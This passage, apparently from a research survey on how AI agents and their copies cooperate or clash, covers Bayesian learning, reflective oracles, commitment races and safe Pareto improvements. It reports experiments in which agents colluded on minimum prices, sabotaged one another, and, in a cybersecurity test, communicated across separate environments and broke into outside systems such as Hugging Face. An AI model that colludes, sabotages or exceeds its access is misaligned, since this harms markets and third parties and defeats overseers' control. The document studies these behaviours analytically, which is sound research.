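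Small games were less informative about prices. When sellers with equal costs compete once, theory predicts that they will undercut one another until the price reaches their cost. When they compete repeatedly, many equilibria are possible, including some with higher prices. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round three. Without direct communication, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

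Anthropic also studied agents with incompatible goals. It told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another, so they did not know at first that they faced copies. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents invented a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up their own assignments. A game that offered only fighting and yielding would have left out that option.

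### Agents that gave up their own task

Agents have also given up their own chance of success to help others. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) describes cases that METR, an independent AI evaluator, documented after a cybersecurity experiment at OpenAI. The agents worked in separate environments on their own tasks, but found ways to communicate, shared discoveries and divided up the work. They also broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. One agent at first doubted that it was worth giving up its remaining time to run an experiment for the group. After the others repeatedly urged it, it did so, which effectively ended its own run.

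This is surprising if each agent cares only about its own score. One possible explanation is that training rewarded groups of agents for their combined results. Suppose five agents each have a 20 percent chance of solving their task, but if one gives up, the other four each have a 30 percent chance. The group then expects to solve 1.2 tasks instead of 1. If every agent receives the group's total as its reward, training will reinforce giving up, and the habit may persist in a test that scores each agent separately. OpenAI has said it trains some agents to work together and thinks this led to unplanned collaboration, but that doesn't show that it rewarded them as a group.

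The agent may also have been following instructions. Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, and an agent may treat a request from another agent much like one from a user. Sociology researcher Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University, whose analysis i24NEWS describes, suggests both this explanation and group rewards. Rubin adds that models may have learned self-sacrifice from the many examples in human writing, and stresses that all of these explanations are hypotheses.

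The agents may also have reasoned about one another as copies. If they all expect to think alike, each may favour a shared rule under which whoever can help the group with the least loss to itself does so, since the rule improves everyone's prospects at the outset. But an agent that already knows it must be the one to give up would score higher by breaking the rule, like the numbered copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma once it has read its number. And if the agents cared about the group's success from the start, giving up would not be a sacrifice by their own standards.

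These explanations predict different behavior. If group rewards are responsible, agents should give up their tasks when they estimate that the group will gain more than they lose, even if nobody asks them to. If they are following instructions, their willingness should depend more on how hard the other agents press them. If they are reasoning about copies, they should become less willing to give up their tasks when they learn that the others run a different model and reason differently.

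The agent that gave in after repeated urging fits the second explanation best, but METR also documented agents that acted on their own initiative, and they fit it less well. Comparing these agents with Anthropic's doesn't show which explanation is right, because the two groups differed in their developers, their training and whether their goals conflicted. A controlled experiment could separately vary the pressure, the benefit to the group and the identity of the other agents, much as Za and colleagues separated shared identity from expected agreement.

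## Can an ideal reasoner predict a copy of itself?

An agent that expects its copies to think as it does is predicting them, and they may be predicting it. To predict its copy, it must work out what the copy predicts about it, which depends on what it predicts about the copy, and so on. FairBot and its simulating variant avoid this regress by following a fixed rule for when to cooperate. An ideal reasoner, by contrast, is supposed to work out what the other player will do in any game and then choose its best reply.

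Two copies of a program without randomness seem unable to predict each other perfectly in Matching Pennies, where one player has to match the other's move and the other has to differ. Suppose each copy knows the other's code and predicts it perfectly. If the matcher shows heads, the other copy foresees this and shows tails. But the matcher foresees that too, so it shows tails instead. No pair of moves is consistent with both predictions, however much computing power the copies have. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, quote Binmore's conclusion that a machine cannot both predict its opponents perfectly and take part in the game.

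Game theorists usually avoid the difficulty by assuming that the players are already in a Nash equilibrium. This doesn't explain how players would reach the equilibrium by reasoning.

### Learning to predict an opponent

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each hypothesis about how its opponent plays. After every round, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that best predicted the opponent's move, then plays the best reply to its new forecast. The agent does not use the concept of equilibrium at any step. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that a Bayesian who has seen an opponent usually choose rock might naturally choose paper, although the equilibrium strategy is to mix all three moves evenly.

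In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such agents nevertheless come to play near a Nash equilibrium if they repeat the same game forever, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each agent's prior must also contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Then, for any ε above zero, play almost surely reaches a point after which it closely resembles an equilibrium in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. The agents need not know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

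The grain of truth matters because it limits how wrong an agent can be. Suppose an agent gives the true strategies a prior probability of *w*. For every possible history of play *h*, its forecast ρ then satisfies

ρ(*h*) ≥ *w* μ(*h*),

where μ is the true probability. It follows that the agent's expected forecasting error, added up over the whole game, is at most −log₂ *w* bits. If *w* is 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits. Giving even odds to a move that was certain costs one bit, so the agent can afford only ten mistakes of that size. Its errors must therefore die out. Once every forecast is nearly right, each player's best reply to its forecast is nearly a best reply to the others' real strategies.

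The forecasts become accurate only about situations that arise. Kalai and Lehrer showed that in repeated games, the resulting play still closely matches that of some approximate equilibrium.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the theorem with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player believes the other will cooperate until some round, or forever, but will defect for good if its opponent defects first. The best reply to any such belief is another strategy of the same kind, such as defecting just before the other is likely to. Both priors therefore contain a grain of truth. The players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever, depending on their priors. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other.

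### Why the condition is hard to meet

Adding tit for tat to the list of possible strategies breaks this example. Suppose a player has defected once and its opponent has defected in return. The opponent may be punishing forever, or playing tit for tat and ready to forgive. With the usual payoffs, the player can find out by cooperating once, which loses it 1 point. If the opponent does forgive, restoring cooperation earns the player an extra point in every later round. A patient player should run this test, but no strategy on the list does, so each player's best strategy is now missing from the other's hypotheses.

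Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing strategy to the second player's hypotheses starts a loop. The second player's forecasts change, and so may its best reply. The first player must then add that new reply to its own hypotheses, which may change its best reply too. To avoid the loop, the players need a set of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. The set of all strategies contains them, but it is too large for a prior to give every strategy a positive probability.

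Several impossibility results suggested that no rich set would work. Wyeth and colleagues summarise John Nachbar's results, from 1997 and 2005, as a conflict between four requirements in games such as Matching Pennies:

- The players can learn to predict every strategy in the set.
- If the set contains a strategy, it also contains simple variations, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
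- For every strategy in the set that uses randomness, the set has one without randomness that makes only moves the random one makes reasonably often.
- The set always contains a strategy that is at least close to a best reply.

To see the conflict, suppose the matcher's best strategy *s* involves no randomness. By the second requirement, the set also contains the strategy that always shows the opposite of what *s* shows, and *s* loses every round against it. But if the matcher could learn to predict this opponent, it would start to win.

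Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. A rational player randomises between two moves only when it expects exactly the same payoff from both. Adding a tiny random amount to each payoff makes the chance of an exact tie zero, so the players almost surely stop randomising. In Matching Pennies, they then either fail to predict each other or don't use their predictions to win.

The same difficulty affects AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Roughly, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each one a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so simpler environments get more weight. It updates these weights as it observes the world and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over the whole future. No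 program can compute those choices, so AIXI's hypotheses don't include an environment that contains a second AIXI. When two of them meet, neither has a grain of truth about the other.

### An oracle that may answer at random

In the theory of computing, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. The best-known kind reports whether a given program will ever stop. A machine with such an oracle can predict ordinary programs, but in general it can't predict another machine with the same oracle.

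Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a different kind, the reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "Does this program return 1 with probability greater than *p*?", and the program may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom removes the contradiction in Matching Pennies. Let each copy ask whether the other is more likely to show heads than tails, and then make the winning move:

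1. Suppose the matcher shows heads more than half the time. The other copy learns this and always shows tails.
2. The matcher learns that the other copy shows tails, so it always shows tails too. This contradicts the assumption in step 1.
3. The same argument, with heads and tails swapped, shows that the matcher can't show tails more than half the time.
4. The matcher must therefore show heads exactly half the time, and by similar reasoning so must the other copy. The oracle can then answer both questions at random with equal odds, which produces exactly this behaviour.

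Each copy now predicts the other correctly, but only as a probability of one half, so neither knows which side the other's coin will show.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist and that agents using one in this way always play a Nash equilibrium. They also proved that every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. In the game of two robots that must swerve to the same side, one oracle makes both robots go left and another makes both go right. The oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the players reach, and nothing in their reasoning explains why they reach that one.

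These agents follow causal decision theory, so mutual prediction doesn't make them cooperate. To choose between two moves *a* and *b*, an agent asks the oracle whether a test program returns 1 with a probability greater than 1/2. It writes the program so that this probability is

(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) + 1)/2,

where *u* is the expected payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. If the answer is yes, it plays *a*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, dividing the usual payoffs by 3 puts them on this scale, and defecting is then better than cooperating by 1/3 whatever the other copy does. With *a* as defection, the probability is 2/3, so both copies defect.

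### A solution to the grain of truth problem

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build the first large set of hypotheses with a grain of truth. The set contains every environment that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can generate. Bayesian agents that reason about this set are also such programs, so the set includes environments that contain them. It also includes every opponent that an ordinary computer program could implement.

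A grain of truth still doesn't guarantee good play when the agents have to learn what game they are in. In one example, two Bayesian agents play Matching Pennies without knowing it. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and its opponent always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and its opponent one third, although either could win every round by changing its strategy alone. Neither does, because its prior makes it nearly certain that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so it never gets the evidence that would correct this belief.

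Leike and colleagues' remedy is Thompson sampling. From time to time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. This makes it explore enough to correct such beliefs. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best reply approaches 1, even in a game they did not know at the start.

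Wyeth and colleagues prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and are purely Bayesian. They say the 2016 paper did not fully prove one. They construct a single strategy that serves as a forecast for the whole set, because it gives every history at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any strategy in the set gives it. They then prove that the best reply to this forecast is also in the set. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore applies, so Bayesian players of a known repeated game converge to approximate equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up showing heads about half the time without being told to randomise.

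These results avoid Nachbar's conflict by dropping the third requirement. The set contains a random strategy that no deterministic strategy can imitate. In round *t*, it consults the oracle about the *t*-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite of what the oracle indicates. Foster and Young's argument fails because the players' payoffs must be computable, which rules out arbitrary random changes. The oracle's treatment of programs that never finish can also shift the forecasts enough to make the values of two moves exactly equal.

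No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is "limit-computable". A program can approach it by guessing answers to the first *k* questions, running the relevant programs for *k* steps to look for inconsistencies, and revising its guesses whenever it reaches a dead end. The guesses eventually converge to the right answers, but there is no general way to tell how close they are at any given moment.

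### Agents that predict their own actions

The Bayesian agents described so far, which Meulemans and colleagues call decoupled, form beliefs about the world around them and choose their actions separately. An embedded Bayesian agent instead forms beliefs about whole "universes", each describing the agent's behaviour and everything it interacts with. It predicts and learns from both its own actions and its observations, so its own choice can be evidence about what a similar agent will do.

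Suppose an agent about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma gives these probabilities to the four possible outcomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 40% | 10% |
| Agent defects | 10% | 40% |

If the agent cooperates, it becomes 80 percent sure that the other player will too, and expects 1.6 points. If it defects, it becomes 80 percent sure that the other player will defect, and expects 1.4 points, so it cooperates. A decoupled agent with the same overall expectations thinks the other player is 50 percent likely to cooperate, whatever it does itself. It expects 1 point from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it defects.

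Meulemans and colleagues use mutual information to measure how closely an agent's beliefs link its own behaviour to the rest of the universe. Mutual information is how much learning one reveals about the other on average. In this example it is about 0.28 bits. It would be 0 if the two moves were independent and 1 if they always matched. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent knows that the moves always match, so it cooperates.

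These calculations make sense only if the agent has what Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty, meaning that it gives every possible history, including every action of its own, a probability above zero. An agent that was certain it would cooperate could not work out what its defection would be evidence of. The agent can meet this condition by treating as possible just one universe in which everything happens at random.

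An embedded agent can also use its predictions of itself to avoid planning for the whole future. It compares only its possible next moves and predicts the later ones. As it learns that it always picks the better next move, its predictions come to include that extra step of planning. Each further comparison adds another step. Under further assumptions, its choices approach those of an agent that plans without limit.

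### Embedded equilibrium

In an embedded equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given how similar the players really are. This definition doesn't assume, as Nash equilibrium does, that the others would keep their strategies if one player changed its own. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each strategy only has to be best according to that player's own beliefs, and play never contradicts those beliefs.

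Meulemans and colleagues proved that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games, and to an embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions. When the agents see different parts of what happens, their private histories can be correlated, and the theorem gives a weaker kind of subjective equilibrium that allows for this correlation.

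The word "subjective" matters because an agent never observes what would have accompanied the move it didn't make. If two copies each believe that the other would defect even if they themselves cooperated, both defect in every round, and nothing they see proves them wrong. Experience also makes the belief harder to correct. As an agent learns to predict its own defection, it assigns less probability to universes in which it cooperates, but its beliefs about the consequences of cooperating depend entirely on those universes.

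Meulemans and colleagues showed that one can meet the grain of truth condition with reflective oracles or with their own alternative, the "reflective universal inductor". This is an idealised predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They proved that it exists and that its hypotheses can include every universe a program can generate.

The framework doesn't settle the dispute over the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, because the agents cooperate only if they follow evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues chose this theory partly because it allows new ways to cooperate and partly because it fits today's foundation models, which also predict their own outputs. They also describe a causal version, in which the agent doesn't treat its own action as evidence about which universe it is in. This agent would defect against its twin even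 if it had a perfect model of the twin.

### Does simplicity favour similar agents?

An agent with no proof that it faces a copy might still have a reason to expect the other agent to be similar. A universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because one description can cover both. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a prior which favours simple universes, as AIXI's does, always links an agent's behaviour to its environment to some degree. Predictions that use this link are at least as good, on average across the universes the prior covers, as predictions that ignore it.

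"To some degree" may not be enough for cooperation. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent, and another 20 bits to add that the other player runs the same program. A universe with two copies then takes about 1,020 bits to describe, compared with 2,000 for one that pairs the agent with a particular unrelated program of the same length. The universe with two copies is therefore 2⁹⁸⁰ times more probable under the prior. But there are so many unrelated programs that their combined probability is far greater than the copy's. Before seeing any evidence, the agent would give the copy a probability of only about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million, which is far too low to justify cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

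The prior makes similarity much easier to discover. In this example, an agent with this prior would need about 20 bits of evidence to seriously consider that its opponent is an exact copy, whereas an agent that treated the two programs as unrelated would need about 1,000. Partial similarities, such as shared subroutines, could also raise the chance that the two agents make the same choice. The size of this effect depends on the agents, and the theorem gives no general figure.

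### What this establishes about physical machines

These results show that agents can all predict one another and choose their best replies without contradiction, as long as some predictions can be probabilities. Binmore's argument therefore rules out perfect prediction of each move, but not accurate prediction of how likely each move is.

These results don't show that any physical machine can do this. No computer has a reflective oracle. The convergence theorems describe the strategies that an endless series of approximations approaches, not the approximation a computer has reached by a given time. An agent with an oracle can learn to predict an opponent that is an ordinary program, but no ordinary program can be such an agent.

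Learning could also take an extremely long time. If an opponent takes a billion bits to describe, a prior based on simplicity may give it a weight of around 2 to the power of minus a billion. The theorem then guarantees only that the total forecasting error is at most about a billion bits, though the real error could be much smaller.

All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It seems more reasonable still for exact copies, because they run the same program, including whatever method it uses in place of an oracle.

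Wyeth and colleagues note that agents with limited computing power must eventually stop reasoning about each other, and that a reflective oracle is only one model of how they might stop. The stopping rule alone can determine what copies do. For example, two ε-grounded FairBots would both defect if the innermost simulation defected instead of cooperating, although each would still predict the other correctly.

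## What must be assumed before these results apply to superintelligent agents?

A superintelligent agent, meaning one far more capable than any human, would still be a physical machine without an oracle, but it might come close enough to an ideal reasoner for the theory to describe it. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky made a strong claim of this kind: "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". He meant this to cover agents with different goals. In his example, an AI that wants paperclips checks designs by an AI that wants staples. The designer commits to sharing the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. A checker that can verify this commitment has a reason to pass them. Humans can't reason reliably about the code of such AIs, so Yudkowsky expects the deal to exclude them.

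A participant in the discussion of *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues more simply that "sufficiently rational agents will never go to war", because war wastes resources. If both sides agree on their chances of winning, they can divide the prize in proportion to those chances instead of fighting. If they can't divide it, they can draw lots. Clifton gives an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two countries dispute a territory and trust the same war simulator. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to each country, their chances are even, and fighting would reduce each country's payoff by 3. Fighting is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to each on average, while accepting the result of one simulated war is worth 5.

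The opposing case is that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee such deals. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, introduce a series of essays on conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs). One of these, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, traces costly conflict between rational agents to three main causes. The agents may have private information, be unable to commit to a settlement, or each aim for a good outcome but make incompatible choices. For example, the loser of a simulated war has no reason to hand over the territory unless something binds it to the result.

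Clifton accepts that AGIs may be much better than people at sharing information and making binding commitments. They could let others inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But these abilities don't ensure that their choices will be compatible. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks people who make the usual arguments for this are overconfident. The two sides disagree mainly about how much confidence is justified.

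### Chicken between copies

Copies should be the easiest case for Yudkowsky's claim, since they start with the same code. But even copies can do very badly in the game of Chicken, depending on how they reason about each other. These are the payoffs Clifton uses:

| | Column yields | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Row goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose Column goes straight with probability *p*. Row's average payoff is −*p* from yielding and (1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 1 − 11*p* from going straight. These are equal when *p* = 1/10, so in the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, each copy goes straight 10 percent of the time. They crash in 1 percent of games, and each copy's average payoff is −0.1.

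Superrational copies choose the probability *p* of going straight that is best when both use it. When only one goes straight, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. Each copy is equally likely to be in either position, so these payoffs cancel out on average, and crashes leave each with an expected payoff of −10*p*². This is highest when *p* is 0, so both always yield.

Row and Column need not be exactly alike. Suppose Column reasons as Row does with probability *b* and otherwise yields. Going straight earns Row 1 − 11*b* on average, while yielding earns 0, so Row should yield under evidential decision theory (EDT) once *b* exceeds 1/11. A crash is so bad for Row that even a small chance of matching is enough, whereas the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 1/2.

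Now suppose each copy can lock its steering wheel before the game, where the other can see it. If only one does, the other yields, so the one that locked gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both lock their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash. Suppose also that they both yield if neither locks. The choice of whether to lock then has the same payoffs as the original game, and a copy gains by locking if it thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that the other will too. But exact copies with the same information reach the same conclusion at the same moment, so if one locks its wheel, both do, and they crash.

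The copies are equally intelligent and face the same payoffs in all three cases, but they average −0.1, 0 or −10 depending on how they reason and whether they can commit in advance. Predicting their average therefore requires knowing much more about them than that they are intelligent.

### The assumptions

The table lists eight assumptions behind the results on copies, with an example of a result that needs each one.

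| Assumption | A result that needs it | Does more intelligence make it likelier? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable goals and near-optimal choices | Predictions that agents will play an equilibrium | Yes for choices, not clearly for goals |
| Common knowledge of those goals and choices | Hofstadter's argument for cooperation | Partly |
| Copies remain alike after different experiences | Cooperation in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Perhaps less likely |
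| A way to verify what the other agent is | Program equilibrium | Unclear, because faking may improve too |
| A shared decision theory that links the copies' choices | Cooperation without contracts or readable code | Unknown |
| Agreement on which equilibrium to play | Good outcomes in games with several equilibria | Not by itself |
| No private information | Dividing a prize by the likely result of a war | Probably, since agents could disclose more |
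| No gain from committing first | Safe play in Chicken | Not clearly |

### Goals, choices and common knowledge

An equilibrium is a poor guide to what agents will do if they choose badly. KataGo played Go far better than any human, yet its choices were far from optimal against an opponent trained to beat it. More intelligence should bring an agent's choices closer to optimal in a fixed game, but its copies will also be more capable, and the games they play may have many more options. Clifton adds that a trained system may follow a messy set of rules of thumb that no simple goal describes.

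Intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants. Clifton warns that developers who select agents for how well they do relative to their opponents may produce agents that value harming others. Suppose each copy in a game of Chicken cares only about its own payoff minus the other's. If the other yields, going straight is worth 2 and yielding is worth 0. If the other goes straight, going straight is worth 0 and yielding is worth −2. Going straight is better in both cases, so two such copies always crash. They don't count the crash as a loss because it hurts both equally, and greater intelligence would only make them surer of their choice.

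A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Hofstadter's players need common knowledge that they are rational. Exact copies can instead rely on their shared program, and the Bayesian players in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem can learn from repeated play. Without common knowledge, rational agents can crash in Chicken. Suppose two copies are each 95 percent sure that the other will yield. Each then expects a payoff of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 from going straight and −0.05 from yielding, so both go straight and crash.

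In a game of Chicken, a more intelligent copy should notice that the other copy has the same reason to go straight. Intelligence helps less when the other agent is not a copy. A participant in the discussion of *Self-modification as a game theory problem* points out that an agent that can prove it is rational may also be able to fake the proof.

### Staying a copy, and showing it

Copies that receive different inputs grow less alike if they keep learning or rewrite their own code, and the case for cooperating then depends on how similar they still are. A more capable agent may learn and modify itself more, so it could diverge from its copies faster. It might, however, choose to avoid changing the part of its program that deals with copies, but only if it saw the value of this early enough.

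Verification is easiest when an agent makes the copy itself. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* suggests that an agent could build its successor inside a simulated environment, where it can see all of the successor's inner workings. The agent can't inspect a copy it meets years later in this way, and that copy might show it false code, which would undermine any program equilibrium.

Clifton describes two further obstacles. First, a very complex agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that others could learn it only by running simulations that need a lot of compute. Second, early AGIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another. Even if they could build more transparent successors, they might not take the time, for fear of falling behind their rivals. The assumption that agents can inspect one another could therefore hold for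 mature superintelligences but fail for early AGIs.

### A shared decision theory

Exact copies share a decision theory. If that theory is causal decision theory (CDT), they defect in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma however intelligent they are. If two agents are similar but not identical and follow different theories, one may cooperate while the other defects.

It is unclear whether superintelligent agents would all come to hold the same decision theory. Philosophers who know all the main arguments still disagree. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni writes that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves. An agent judges a change of theory by the theory it already has, so later AIs may inherit whatever theory their developers or earlier AIs happened to favour.

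Some theorists expect advanced agents to become "updateless", meaning they would follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything about their situation. Two numbered copies that did this would ignore their numbers and cooperate. But *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An agent may therefore want to become updateless before others do, even if it hasn't yet worked out which policy is best.

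### Agreeing on an equilibrium

Readable code can make good equilibria possible without ensuring that agents reach one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0.

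Each person can submit a flexible program, which asks for that person's favourite slot but gives in to an opponent that always demands its own, or a stubborn program, which never gives in. The best reply to a flexible program is a stubborn one. If each person thinks the other will probably be flexible, both submit stubborn programs and the two people never meet. This happens even though each person made the best choice given their beliefs and each program could read the other perfectly.

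Agents may also disagree about what is fair. In an example from Kokotajlo, two AGIs decide early on to punish anyone who makes unfair demands, but one defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

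Suppose A and B have 100 units of a resource to divide, and that A can use all of it but B can use only 50. Under the Nash solution, each gets 50. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each gets two thirds of the most it could use, which is 66.7 for A and 33.3 for B. If A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B follows the Nash solution, they demand 116.7 units between them, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

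Exact copies would at least use the same rule. More intelligence would help other agents calculate the action each rule implies, but that calculation doesn't determine which rule to use.

### Private information

Two copies can have the same weights without knowing each other's resources or what each other's clients want. This can lead to conflict even if they agree on everything else. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 10, and a war would cost each of them 1. B knows whether it is strong, with a 70 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 percent chance. A thinks the two are equally likely. A strong B expects 7 − 1 = 6 from a war, so it will accept any share of at least 6, while a weak B will accept 2.

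A can avoid war for certain by demanding only 4. If it demands 8 instead, a weak B gives in and a strong B fights, and fighting leaves A with an average of 3 − 1 = 2. Demanding 8 therefore earns A an average of 5 overall, so A demands 8 and fights half the time. A strong B can't prevent the war by saying that it is strong, because a weak B would say so too.

If a strong agent can prove its strength, it will, so an agent that offers no proof reveals that it is weak. Disclosure fails as a solution when the proof would also reveal something else, such as the design of a secret weapon. Clifton suggests that agents could avoid this problem by making copies of themselves that inspect one another and report back only what is needed for a bargain. If agents can disclose information on condition that the other side commits not to misuse it, there is always an equilibrium without wasteful conflict.

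Greater ability probably helps agents meet this assumption more than it helps them meet most of the others. But small improvements could make matters worse. For example, agents that can make more credible commitments might make more threats and end up carrying out more of them.

### The race to commit

Kokotajlo argues that agents that care only about future consequences have a reason to commit as early as possible. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to threats it believes. It may therefore gain by committing before it learns what others have committed to. Whether an agent learns of a rival's commitment before choosing its own matters more than which of them commits first in clock time. An agent that keeps thinking about its rivals may lose out by discovering a commitment that it then gives in to.

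In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource, and neither can see the other's commitment until after a delay. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But a rival that could see this promise would exploit it by demanding more, so each may prefer a commitment without exceptions.

Kokotajlo argues that superintelligence may not prevent the disaster, because agents are under pressure to commit early, when they may not yet be wise enough to see it coming. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but they may not be as rare among AIs. An AI may be able to bind itself for life by changing its code, which people can't do at will, and it may care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

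*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, proposed that an agent could resist the pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, weaker claim is that the method can stop a slight overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

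Clifton notes that an agent that monitors its rival closely may see a commitment in time to avoid making an incompatible one. But transparency also gives agents more reason to commit. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't be sure of avoiding a clash may still be able to make it less harmful. One way to do this is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with.

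Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative whose judgment it trusts but can't predict. Both representatives would arm their countries, since an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both countries then demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

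The parliaments can improve on this without knowing what the representatives will do:

1. Each tells its representative not to raise an army. The instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one.
2. Each also tells its representative to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3, although such a clash is harmless and really gives each country 1.
3. The representatives now face a game with the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands as before.
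4. If the demands clash, there is no war.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time. Without the new instructions, there is a war in 1 case out of 16, and each country averages 0.75. With them, each averages 1. The improvement doesn't depend on this equilibrium, because no combination of demands leaves either country worse off than before, but it assumes that the representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way.

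A related idea is the surrogate goal, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces to unpublished 2016 work by Oesterheld. Developers design an agent to respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, the same way it would respond to a threat against what its owner values. If others then make the harmless threat instead, nobody loses anything important when they carry it out.

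DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé apply safe Pareto improvements to programs that can read each other. Their "renegotiation" programs work out what outcome their usual strategies would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same better one, they switch to it. In the meeting example, two stubborn assistants could fall back on slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player expects to do at least as well with a program that guarantees it the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other would make one player better off without making another worse off. In Chicken that payoff is −1, the same as yielding to a driver who goes straight, so the guarantee limits the loss from a clash to 1 instead of 10.

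The remedy can backfire if agents become bolder because a clash does less harm. Suppose two copies play Chicken knowing that each will now lose only 1 in a crash. Going straight is then better than yielding if the other yields, and no worse if the other goes straight. If both always go straight, each gets −1, compared with the −0.1 they averaged when crashes were deadly. If they still go straight only 10 percent of the time, their average rises to −0.01. DiGiovanni therefore looks for conditions under which agents would not demand more just because they expect conflict to be less harmful.

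The proof also assumes that players choose their programs independently, can verify exactly how the other program would respond to alternatives, and don't expect others to punish a willingness to renegotiate. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the independence assumption may not be essential. One of the 2024 programs also needs fixing, because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

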